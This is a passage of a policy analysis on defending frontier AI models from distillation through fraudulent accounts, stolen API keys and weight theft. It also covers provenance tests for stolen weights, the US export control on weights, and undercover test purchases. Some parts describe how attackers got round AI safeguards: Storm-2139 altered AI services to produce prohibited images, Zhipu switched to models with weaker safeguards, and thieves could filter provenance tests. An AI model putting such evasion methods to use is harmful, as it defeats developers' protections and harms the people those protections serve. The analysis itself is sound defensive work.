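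Early detection also matters, because a developer can't take back answers it has already given. Anthropic says it caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### Researchers and other bulk users

Many honest customers send large numbers of repetitive requests. An evaluator who puts 2,000 questions to five versions of a model, ten times each, sends 100,000 requests, as many as in Google's case. If the test covers a narrow skill, the questions will be narrow, and they may ask the model to show its reasoning so that the evaluator can study that too. Companies that use a model to label documents produce similar traffic.

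They differ mostly in purpose, which isn't visible in the requests. But an evaluator usually has less reason to hide and can work from one account in its own name. A developer could let research groups register large tests in advance and not intervene as long as the traffic matches what they described. However, Anthropic says that fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and that it has tightened verification for all of these. Registration would also attract people posing as researchers, so someone would have to check applicants properly. Small groups without a well-known institution behind them will probably find these checks hardest to pass.

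A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), recommends another response, which is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. This might work against a proxy service that would replace a banned account within minutes. It would be worse than a ban for an honest customer, who would notice a ban and could appeal it. An evaluator who unknowingly received altered answers might publish wrong results about the model's abilities or safety. Developers should at least exempt registered evaluators, and preferably use the technique only on accounts they have linked by several independent signs.

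Detection also requires developers to watch their customers closely. Xataka reports that in March 2026 Anthropic began using a mechanism that looked for signs of Chinese users and companies, without telling users, and withdrew it after a researcher discovered it. Xataka also reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure would be about 0.2% of that number, so Anthropic must have blocked nearly all of the accounts for other reasons. It would be useful to publish how many of the blocked accounts belonged to honest people.

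### Stolen credentials

Some resellers use a real customer's credentials instead of inventing a customer. Many companies connect their software to a model with an API key, a long password that the developer uses to identify the company and bill its account. Anyone who obtains the key can send requests in the company's name. The company may already have passed every identity check, so checking it again would not help detect the reseller.

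In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of unnamed people over one such business in a Virginia federal court, partly under US computer-fraud law, and obtained permission to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and called the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group used customers' credentials, which it found exposed in public sources, to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own. Microsoft says the group then altered what the services would do and resold the access, with instructions for producing prohibited material such as sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

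Microsoft divided those involved into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. The users never had to steal anything themselves, and Microsoft's records would have shown only the customer whose credentials the group had taken. The case concerned harmful images, but the same kind of stolen access can also be used for distillation. Anthropic says that the proxy services behind the distillation campaigns also use stolen keys and cards. In a separate criminal case, Anthropic found that an attacker had used one company's stolen key for about three weeks.

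The victim of this kind of theft can notice it. A company that normally sends 2,000 requests on a weekday and suddenly sends 40,000 on a Sunday will see the difference on its bill, if not sooner. The developer can also compare the new requests with the old ones and ask the company about them through a known contact. A victim has every reason to help, whereas a front company would confirm that everything was in order. The three weeks in Anthropic's example suggest that detection can be slow, perhaps because nobody was watching the bill or because the thief's use was small compared with the company's own. Spending limits and alerts, which customers can usually set themselves, would help with larger thefts.

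### Sharing signals between developers

Detecting a campaign may only push it towards a competitor. Anthropic says that Zhipu stopped trying to distil Claude's hacking skills from the Fable model, which has stronger safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, November 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot had begun to distil those companies' models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

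Developers can reduce this problem by sharing their findings with one another. If Anthropic bans 5,000 accounts and passes on their network addresses and payment details in a scrambled form, another developer can look for matches without learning anything about Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Including cloud providers is important because they resell access to several developers' models and may see more of a campaign than any single developer does. The three agencies recommend comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests to many models.

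Sharing information about suspicious accounts can harm evaluators, who often send the same questions to every leading model to compare them. This looks more like an organised campaign when developers combine their records than it does to any one developer. A mistaken ban could also spread, so that a researcher wrongly flagged by one developer loses access to every developer's models. Developers should therefore share the evidence behind a suspicion as well as the account name, and correct the record when a customer gives a satisfactory explanation.

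Some evidence suggests that the defences are having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model. According to one unnamed person familiar with the matter, increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is more useful than a count of banned accounts because it concerns what the company could do afterwards. But large models are often late for many reasons, and a single anonymous source can't show how much of the delay the safeguards caused.

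### Claims by interested parties

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, whose models are often much cheaper. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls, and its February disclosure argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. These interests don't make its account numbers wrong, and a company that could see the traffic would be expected to report it first. But they do make Anthropic's interpretation less reliable than its counts. Anthropic itself decided which accounts were fraudulent and which of their exchanges were meant for training. An outside auditor could examine a random sample of the 24,000 accounts under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often it agreed with Anthropic's classifications.

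The US government has backed the developers' claims, but its account contains at least one mistake about dates. The September advisory says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Those listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in early 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download, so using it would not have required a false account. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies did not check every item carefully. That is a reason for caution about the advisory's stronger claims, such as that distillation forms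 the "core" of these companies' strategy.

After a White House memo in April 2026 described "industrial-scale" campaigns, China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Critics outside China point out that American developers also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission, as Computer Weekly notes. That criticism is relevant to whether distillation should be called theft, but not to whether these companies used false accounts.

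### Contracts, crimes and government measures

Breaking a developer's terms of service is normally a breach of contract, not a crime. The developer can close the account and sue, but a lawsuit against a company in Beijing over accounts opened by a reseller would be slow, and a judgment might be impossible to enforce. Stealing an API key or paying with a stolen card is a crime in the United States whatever the terms say. A lab that knowingly buys access through stolen cards is therefore in a very different position from one that pays an unauthorised reseller without knowing how it gets its accounts. The developers' reports tend to call both illicit distillation, and there is little public evidence of what each lab knew.

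Kratsios's April memo promised that the government would share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry the Chinese developers much. House bill H.R. 8283 targets the theft of AI models. It had not yet passed in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to approve it and the government to put the labs involved on the Entity List.

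By mid-October the government had listed no company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). It listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex in November, but over chips, in the Megaspeed case. A listing for distillation would make it harder for a lab to buy American hardware. It would do little about the false accounts, because Anthropic already refuses to sell to these companies and the resellers open the accounts in other people's names.

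## Stolen model weights: what buyer, seller and host can verify

A company that obtains a stronger model's weights can run the model without an account and train away its safeguards, whereas distillation gives it only an imitation. As of early December 2026, no developer or government seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a victim may not notice the copying or may prefer to keep quiet. Most of the evidence on detection comes from two leaks, a prosecution over other AI secrets, and experiments on fairly small models.

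### How weights differ from chips

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send it abroad in about 13 minutes without a customs check or a freight forwarder.

Producing the file is far more expensive. Training with 10²⁶ operations would take an H100 about 35 million hours at 40% of its top eight-bit speed, which would cost about $87 million at the rental price of $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and every copy works as well as the original, whereas a chip smuggler has to move each chip. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, justified strictness partly on the grounds that it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading across the world after even one diversion.

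The new owner still needs chips to run the model, but so few that the order would not attract much attention. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the file, and two eight-chip servers would be enough for modest use. At the price Earthmade allegedly paid, the two servers would cost about $564,000.

### Arrow's paradox

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow described a basic difficulty in selling information. Buyers can't judge what the information is worth until they see it, but by then they already have it and need not pay. Lawful sellers get round this with patents, confidentiality agreements and reputations, but a thief can't, because these all depend on courts or on trading under a real name.

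If the thief sends the weights first, the buyer can test them and then refuse to pay. If the buyer pays first, the thief can send random numbers or a free model under another name. Sending part of the file helps very little, because an incomplete model doesn't work and a fragment of one model looks much like a fragment of another. A go-between could hold both the file and the money, but could also keep a copy of the weights.

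Even a buyer who receives the real weights can't confirm that nobody else has them. The seller still has a copy and can sell it again, and every customer can resell theirs. This lowers the price, as does the chance that the developer will release a better model within months.

If a working copy of the weights is worth $10 million to a buyer who thinks one offer in 20 is genuine, the buyer should pay at most $500,000 for an offer that can't be checked. A seller who really had the weights and risked prison by selling them might well refuse that price, but a fraudster would accept it. As genuine sellers drop out, a larger share of the remaining offers is fake and the price falls further. George Akerlof described the same process in the used-car market in 1970.

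This gives developers some protection against thieves who steal weights to sell them, but none against an intelligence service that steals them for its own government or an employee who takes them to a company that already trusts him.

### What a buyer can learn from the answers

A seller could keep the weights and let the buyer query the model. The buyer would learn much about its quality, for instance by asking difficult questions with known answers and comparing the results with those from the developer's public service.

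But good answers show only that the seller can get answers from the model. A seller with an ordinary account could pass each question to the developer's service and return the reply, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did with some of their own customers' requests. Good answers also can't show that the seller would hand over the same model after payment, or that nobody has tampered with it. To rule out this kind of relay, the buyer and seller would probably have to meet in person at a machine worth half a million dollars, and both have good reason to avoid meeting.

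Investigators can use this distrust, because genuine buyers and sellers need several rounds of messages, samples and demonstrations before money changes hands, and each round creates evidence. If a seller offers a fragment of the file as proof, the developer can search its own copy for the same numbers. A match of even a few thousand in sequence would be practically impossible by chance. An undercover investigator with the developer's help can tell a real offer from a fake, which an ordinary buyer can't do. US trade-secret law also covers attempts, so a person who pays an undercover agent for a worthless file, believing it to be stolen, may still have committed a crime.

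### Two leaks and a prosecution

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files had spread too widely to recall. If the approved researchers all received identical files, nobody could tell from a leaked copy which of them had passed it on.

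In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of closed models from Mistral, a French developer. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. He said the leaked version carried a watermark (a hidden mark). If each customer's copy has a different watermark, the mark can narrow the search to one company, but Mensch did not say publicly whether Mistral had marked its copies this way.

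Both leaks were easy to detect because the leakers gave the files away in public. We can learn little from them about a thief who keeps the weights private. In both cases, the developer had also already shared the file with outsiders, and the leakers did not need to break into anything.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how an insider can go unnoticed, although it concerned designs for Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, not model weights. According to the indictment, Ding began uploading confidential material to a personal account in May 2022, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Google learned in late 2023 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as chief executive of one of these companies, which he had founded. It then searched his network records and found the uploads, about 19 months after they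 began. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

So for more than a year, Google had the records that exposed Ding, but it examined them closely only after something outside its systems raised a suspicion. The documents he took were also much smaller than a large model's weights, which made their transfer harder to notice. Ding did not need to persuade a stranger that the material was genuine, because he planned to use it in his own company.

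### Watching the developer's systems

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways to steal a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. It defined five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach that level soon without government help. For the near term, they advised developers to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and limit what the interfaces to those systems can send out.

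Developers have since adopted some of these measures. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic said these protections did not aim to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as well-resourced state programmes. Google DeepMind has used RAND's security levels in its safety framework. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to block internet connections from sensitive systems unless staff specifically approved them. These accounts come mostly from the companies, and outsiders can't easily check how well the measures work.

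Because model weights are so large, limiting outgoing data can slow their theft, but the limit has to apply to each machine. A service that writes a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out four terabytes, so the theft of a one-terabyte weight file could go unnoticed in the total. A single server that writes 5,000 tokens a second sends only 20 kilobytes a second. If the developer caps the server at that rate, sending the file would take about 580 days. An intruder who controlled 1,000 such servers could in principle finish in 14 hours, so the developer also needs strict rules about who can change the software on many machines at once.

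Staff access is harder to limit. Researchers need to load, alter and test the weights, and requiring two people to approve every use would slow them down considerably. The developer can require two-person approval only for copying the file elsewhere and record all other uses. Somebody also has to review the records, as the Ding case suggests. Comparing network logs with badge and travel records would help. For example, if an employee's badge opens a door in California while his account connects from Beijing, the developer has reason to contact him.

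Developers also have to protect copies outside their own buildings. BIS noted that American developers may need to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service. Each copy needs the same protection as the original, and the site where it is stored often belongs to a cloud partner with its own staff.

### What a hosting company can check

A hosting company sees how heavily a customer uses the chips and how large the customer's files are, unless the customer has encrypted them. Neither is suspicious, because thousands of companies lawfully run large models that anyone may download. The host could ask where the model came from, but a thief can show a false licence or claim to have trained it.

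An exact copy is easy to recognise. The developer can compute a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and give it to hosts to compare with the files they hold, without revealing anything about the weights. But changing a single weight produces an entirely different checksum, and people routinely change all the weights for innocent reasons, such as storing them less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper chips. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed version of this kind, so a checksum would have helped only if Mistral had also recorded one for that version.

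If the host can read the customer's file, its weights can be compared directly with the developer's. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this that can still find a relationship after one set of weights has changed. The developer would not want to send its weights to every host, so a neutral laboratory would have to compare the files. This seems reasonable when there is already some evidence against a customer, but as a routine check it would mean handing every honest customer's most valuable file to a third party.

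### Testing a model through its answers

If the thief offers the model to the public, anyone can query it, and the developer can test whether it derives from their own model. Mistral's users did this informally. Researchers have since built tests with measured error rates, often called provenance testing or fingerprinting. Fingerprinting can also mean, more narrowly, training a model in advance to give an unusual reply to a secret question, but the tests below don't require this.

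In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether a suspect model was adapted from another model. An adapted model usually keeps much of the original's behavior, so they send both models the same short, random prompts and count how often the two choose the same next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete in the same way. They then compare the suspect with several unrelated models to see how much agreement arises by coincidence.

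Suppose a suspect model agrees with the developer's model on 40% of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar unrelated model on 25%. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain a gap between 27% and 25%.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. The test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. This is a good result for a method that needs only a model's answers, but, as with flagged chip orders, the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common real cases are. If half of the pairs in a trial were related, and the test found 85% of those with 95% of its positive results correct, it would wrongly flag about 4.5% of the unrelated pairs. If an investigator then used the same test on 1,000 public services, ten of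 which ran a stolen model, it would flag eight or nine of the ten and about 44 of the others, so only about 16% of the flagged services would be running a stolen model.

Independently developed models can also resemble each other because they were trained on similar data. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this, and it matters more in an accusation of theft than in an academic comparison.

### A test based on the order of training

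*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different signal and controls false accusations much more tightly. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an independently trained model should not remember one developer's later examples better than the earlier ones. If a suspect model does, it probably derives from that developer's model.

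The test takes a random sample of the training examples and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. It then calculates the correlation, ρ, between those probabilities and the order in which the original model saw the examples. For *n* examples, the strength of the evidence is:

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can make them detectable. With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, t is about 1, and an independent model would produce a result that strong by chance about one time in six. With a million examples, t is about 10, and that probability, called the p-value, falls below one in 10²². An investigator who accuses only when the p-value is below one in a million could test 10,000 independent models and expect 0.01 false accusations.

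Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 adapted versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The test gave p-values of one in 100 million or lower for all but six. It also suggested that a version of Pythia that researchers often use was trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation.

### What further training does to the signal

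A thief would probably train the stolen model further to improve or disguise it. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how further training affects three tests, two of which use only text that the suspect model generated.

| Test | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model about training examples | Very low p-values with enough questions | Below 10⁻¹⁰ after 544 billion more tokens, using 64 million tokens of questions; below 10⁻⁴ after 2.3 trillion more, using 256 million |
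| Count phrases that its text shares with the training data | Median p-value of 0.00026 from 19.2 million tokens of text | 0.044 after 30% more training; 0.29 after 43% more |
| Compare its text with copies retrained on reshuffled data | Below 0.001 from 320 tokens, for very small models | Little power left once the extra training reaches 1% of the original |

The first test holds up well when a thief trains the model further. Training on trillions more tokens weakens the signal but does not erase it, and would use much of the computing power that the theft was supposed to save. In the three Pythia cases with the weakest results, the adapted models had also become considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The two tests that use only text weaken after much less training, so a developer that can't query the model directly is unlikely to catch a thief who keeps training it.

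These results may not hold for the leading closed models, which are far larger than the ones tested. The weakest Pythia results all came from the smallest models, so size may help, but nobody has shown this for the largest models. The developer also needs a record of its training order and may be reluctant to show it to a court or an outside expert. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only one part of the training data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

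Deliberate evasion is a more serious problem. Nikolić and colleagues mainly tried their test against people who don't know how it works, and left counter-measures to later research. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method, allows for ordinary changes to a model and its settings but assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to detect, filter or alter the test questions. A thief has good reason to make such adaptations, so these tests may be better at catching a start-up that ignores a licence than at catching a careful criminal.

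A positive result also doesn't prove theft. A service that secretly relays questions to the developer's own model would match it perfectly without holding any weights. A distilled model may answer enough like the original to pass a test that compares answers, and the service could also be running a licensed copy. The developer can check its own traffic for relayed questions, and an inspector at the hosting site could establish whether the service runs a local copy. A positive result is most useful as grounds for asking a court to order that inspection.

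### The US export control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced the first US export control on model weights. The control, classified as 4E091, applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria.

Exporting such weights to any country would have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have refused outside a group of close partners such as Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies headquartered in those countries could use an exception if they met security conditions. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips made with US technology. It did not cover published weights, or closed models weaker than the best published one, since there is little to gain from stealing a model when anyone can download a better one. Customers could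 still use the models over a network.

The rule included a red flag for American cloud firms. If the US subsidiary of a company based outside the partner countries used a cloud firm's chips to train a model above the threshold, the cloud firm was supposed to ask whether the customer would send the weights abroad. This requirement made sense because the cloud firm knew roughly how much computing power the customer had used, and the weights had not yet left the country.

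The best argument for the control is that nobody can recall a copy, which makes prevention more important. Licensing would have let BIS examine a foreign site's security before the weights arrived there. It would also have made an unlicensed export a violation in itself, so prosecutors would not have had to rely only on laws against hacking and trade-secret theft.

However, the licence requirement would not have stopped thieves, who don't apply for licences, and BIS thought that developers kept their most advanced weights closely held. The control would therefore have applied mainly to a small number of transfers by companies that already had strong reasons to be careful. BIS based the threshold on training compute because using more of it generally produces a more capable model. Like the threshold Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers, it would have needed regular review as training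 methods improved.

Officials and industry made a broader case against the rule, mostly about chips, but these objections don't address the argument that stolen weights can't be recalled. SIA (2025), comments from the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the rule's approach "poorly calibrated" and disputed BIS's claim that the rule would leave most AI technology unaffected. The Commerce Department said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation", according to Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. BIS also worried about friction with countries that the rule had placed in a second tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). AI companies disagreed about the rule, and Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* notes that some publicly supported it.

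The remote-access rule removed 4E091, the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept some other parts of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips. BIS could presumably have kept the control on weights as well. Its announcement of the new rule did not mention weights.

A narrower control could have dropped the worldwide licence and kept the security conditions for storing weights abroad. Those conditions were due to take effect in January 2026, eight months after the government stopped enforcing the rule, so nobody found out whether they would have improved security. With 4E091 gone, the red flag for cloud firms no longer covers any controlled weights, and an American cloud firm has less reason to ask where a foreign customer will send a newly trained model.

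## Test purchases: how often sellers miss a false buyer

Test purchases can measure how often sellers fill a false buyer's order. An authorised tester places orders under a false identity, and the share that sellers fill is their failure rate. Prosecutions can't provide this rate because they involve only the schemes that somebody noticed. The earlier calculation about flagged orders assumed that a check catches 80% of diversions, and a good test could replace that guess with a measurement.

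### What makes a test fair

To measure how often sellers miss a false buyer, a tester should choose sellers at random and report every refusal. An investigator who keeps trying until someone sells shows that a purchase is possible, but not how often it would succeed. In 2006, for example, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The story led to calls for regulation, but a single order can't show how often such purchases succeed.

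Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen sellers fill the order, the true failure rate is probably between about 21% and 39%. If a tester tries only 30 sellers and all refuse, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

The order also has to contain some sign of the deception that a careful seller could find, and the tester should say which rule or policy the seller was supposed to follow. A failure rate applies only to disguises of similar quality. If the testers' disguise is crude, real smugglers will probably fool sellers more often than the testers did.

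Ideally, the tester would also send the same sellers honest orders from equally unknown buyers, because a seller that refuses every new customer would pass every test with a false order but also turn away honest buyers. The tests below report no such comparison.

### Military and dual-use goods, 2009

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, ran an undercover test between May 2008 and June 2009. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators incorporated a front company, gave it a website and rented mailboxes, then approached American makers and distributors of sensitive equipment. Of the 12 items reported, the investigators bought ten, including a night-vision scope, a gyroscope chip used in guided missiles and a switch that can detonate a nuclear weapon. A distributor lent them encrypted radios. They got a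 price quote for an oscilloscope but didn't buy it because it cost more than $7,500. The distributor confirmed that it would have sold them one.

The true failure rate is unknown despite the result of 12 out of 12, because Kutz does not say how many sellers the investigators approached or whether any refused. The sellers also broke no rule, because US law let them sell these goods within the country without checking the buyer. One manufacturer correctly told GAO that the order had shown none of the government's red flags.

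The most informative results come from sellers who did more than the law required and still missed the false buyer. One ran a public-records check on the fictitious buyer and found nothing suspicious. Another normally sold night-vision equipment only to the military and police, but accepted the front company as a dealer, which would have let it buy in quantity.

GAO also mailed dummy versions of some items to a country known as a transit point for smuggling, with the help of police there. US customs did not inspect the parcels. Officials told GAO that they could not possibly search everything leaving the country. Kutz concluded that the best time to stop such goods is at the original sale.

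The changes Kutz reports were small. One manufacturer dropped a distributor that had not asked for military identification, and another distributor said it would consider voluntary checks on online orders. Congressman Bart Stupak called the gap "an enormous loophole in the law", according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls*. About 15 years later, Janford and Hao Global could still buy restricted chips inside the United States without a licence.

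### Radioactive materials, 2007 to 2022

Buyers of dangerous radioactive materials need a licence even for purchases inside the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues some of these licences and state regulators issue the rest, so GAO could test the officials who issue them as well as the sellers.

In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office obtained a real licence for a shell company, altered it and ordered 45 gauges containing radioactive material. It cancelled the orders before delivery (PBS, 2007). When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned of the test, it suspended part of its licensing programme (World Nuclear News, *Lapses exposed at the NRC*). The NRC then announced that new applicants for such licences would have to receive a visit or come in person to prove who they were (NRC, 2007). It also disputed the danger, comparing the radiation from a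 bomb made with the gauges to that from a CAT scan.

GAO later tested the visits. It set up three fictitious companies and leased vacant premises for them, which it left unfurnished. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), officials who visited two of the companies refused them a licence. The third official accepted the company's assurances, and GAO used the resulting licence to secure commitments from sellers. This is encouraging evidence for site visits, but one failure in three attempts is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. In response to the test, the NRC wrote to the 37 states that issued their own licences and gave officials more training, according to NRC's *Response to Requests for Information*.

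GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the most recent test, which concentrated on sellers. Investigators used shell companies with forged licences, and two US vendors each sold and shipped them enough radioactive material to cause permanent injury. The investigators refused the parcels on delivery to keep the material under the vendors' and shippers' control. A foreign vendor asked the state regulator whether its customer's licence was genuine, although US rules did not require this. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* lists five shell companies, two orders filled and one stopped.

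The foreign vendor's inquiry worked because the licensing authority answered it, not the buyer. US vendors must make the same inquiry for larger quantities, but they could accept a copy of the licence for the quantity GAO ordered. GAO bought twice, showing that a buyer might accumulate an amount that should have triggered the stricter check. A company that rents AI chips at several data centres to stay below the 12 million TPP limit would exploit the same kind of gap.

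NRC staff drafted a rule that would have made vendors confirm licences for the smaller quantity too. The commissioners could not reach a decision, and the NRC abandoned the rule in April 2024, according to its Federal Register notice. In March 2026 GAO still listed both of its recommendations as open. The other recommendation concerned security features that would make licences harder to forge. The NRC expects to finish testing those features in early 2027.

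### DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem with false buyers, because some sequences could help a skilled person make a dangerous virus or toxin. Many suppliers voluntarily screen orders. According to a widely repeated claim, 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order they should have stopped. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) confirm the number in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*. They ordered pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, and from some suppliers also pieces encoding the poison ricin. The influenza pieces were shipped by 24 of 25 suppliers in one group and 12 of 13 in another. The FBI had approved the test, as Esvelt (2024) told the Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*.

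If the 38 suppliers were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 82% and 99%, so this result is much firmer than GAO's. Edison and colleagues also designed the orders so that a supplier following government guidance would detect them. The supposed customer had no publications in molecular biology and gave the address of an organisation without a laboratory.

Each piece was legal to sell, which qualifies the claim that suppliers "should have stopped". The guidance advised suppliers to ask the customer's institution whether the research was legitimate, but no US law required them to. Only one of the 36 suppliers asked for outside authorisation. It asked about the ricin, then shipped the influenza pieces without comment.

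The test can't distinguish suppliers that failed to recognise the DNA from those that recognised it and shipped it anyway. The suppliers' replies are known only through Edison and colleagues, who ran the test. They report that several members of the industry's main screening consortium said they had detected the sequences but shipped them because the pieces were legal and individually harmless. These members also said they couldn't detect orders split among suppliers, and some said that asking for authorisation would lose them customers to less careful firms.

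A smaller repeat test suggests that telling suppliers about a weakness may not be enough to fix it. Edison and colleagues waited until law enforcement was supposed to have spoken to eight US suppliers outside the consortium, then ordered again with no disguise, and all eight shipped. It is unclear how many of those conversations had actually taken place.

The main results describe screening in October 2023, according to an account carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. US rules have since become less certain. Government guidance was only voluntary until an executive order made screening a condition of federal research funding. A later order revoked that requirement in mid-2025, and in June 2026 Epstein and colleagues called the way forward uncertain. France does regulate some of these DNA pieces. Edison and colleagues report that after the French rule became widely known in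 2024, suppliers serving French researchers began to adopt screening tools, including free ones, that they had previously declined.

### What carries over to AI

None of these tests involved AI chips, cloud accounts or model access, so they don't show how often sellers of these would fail to spot a false buyer. They do suggest how to design a test of those sellers and what it would miss. The costs below use the prices assumed earlier, plus an invented budget for the model account.

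| Test order | Rough cost | What it would measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | $282,000, partly recoverable | A reseller's checks on small orders | Site visits and reviews reserved for large orders |
| Eight H100s rented for a day | $480 | A cloud firm's checks on new customers | Checks on customers near the 758-chip limit |
| One account with a closed model | $100 | The developer's checks when someone opens an account | Detection of groups of linked accounts |

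The most expensive purchase that Kutz describes cost $3,600, but buying one server from each of 38 resellers would tie up about $10.7 million. The tester could save money by cancelling once the seller issued an invoice, but some checks happen later. In the Thai case, the chip maker's check came after the buyer had begun to pay, so a test that ended at the invoice would have missed it. Testing with one server also can't show how a seller would treat an order for 750, which should get more scrutiny but gives the seller a much stronger reason to approve it.

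The small number of large server makers also limits what tests can show, because a compliance team that has just discovered one test will be suspicious of the next unfamiliar buyer. Ten tests of one company would therefore give much less information than one test each of ten companies. There are enough resellers to sample, but a reseller that already works with smugglers may refuse a stranger and so appear diligent. Passing a test is therefore only weak evidence that a reseller is honest, though it is good evidence that the reseller is hard to deceive.

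Cloud firms seem the easiest sellers to test first, since renting computing power is cheap and leaves the tester with nothing dangerous or valuable to return. A tester could also keep the account open, change its apparent owner or use after a month, and record how long the firm takes to ask about the change. For model access, a realistic test would need hundreds of linked accounts. The useful measurement would be how many answers the accounts collected before the developer closed them, because a developer that eventually bans every account may still have acted too late.

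GAO could also test officials. Exporters now need a BIS licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Thailand, so investigators could submit applications naming a fictitious data centre, much as they did with the three empty companies. This would be a fairer test than an undercover purchase inside the United States, where chip sellers often have no duty to check the buyer.

### Consent, entrapment and publication

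Sellers in GAO's 2009 test did not consent beforehand, and GAO told them afterwards. Congress had asked for the investigation, which gave GAO a public mandate that a private research group would lack. A private tester who signed a false end-use certificate could face a lawsuit, or prosecution if the false statement ended up in an export filing. At a minimum, testers need written approval from the authorities and a lawyer's advice before they place an order.

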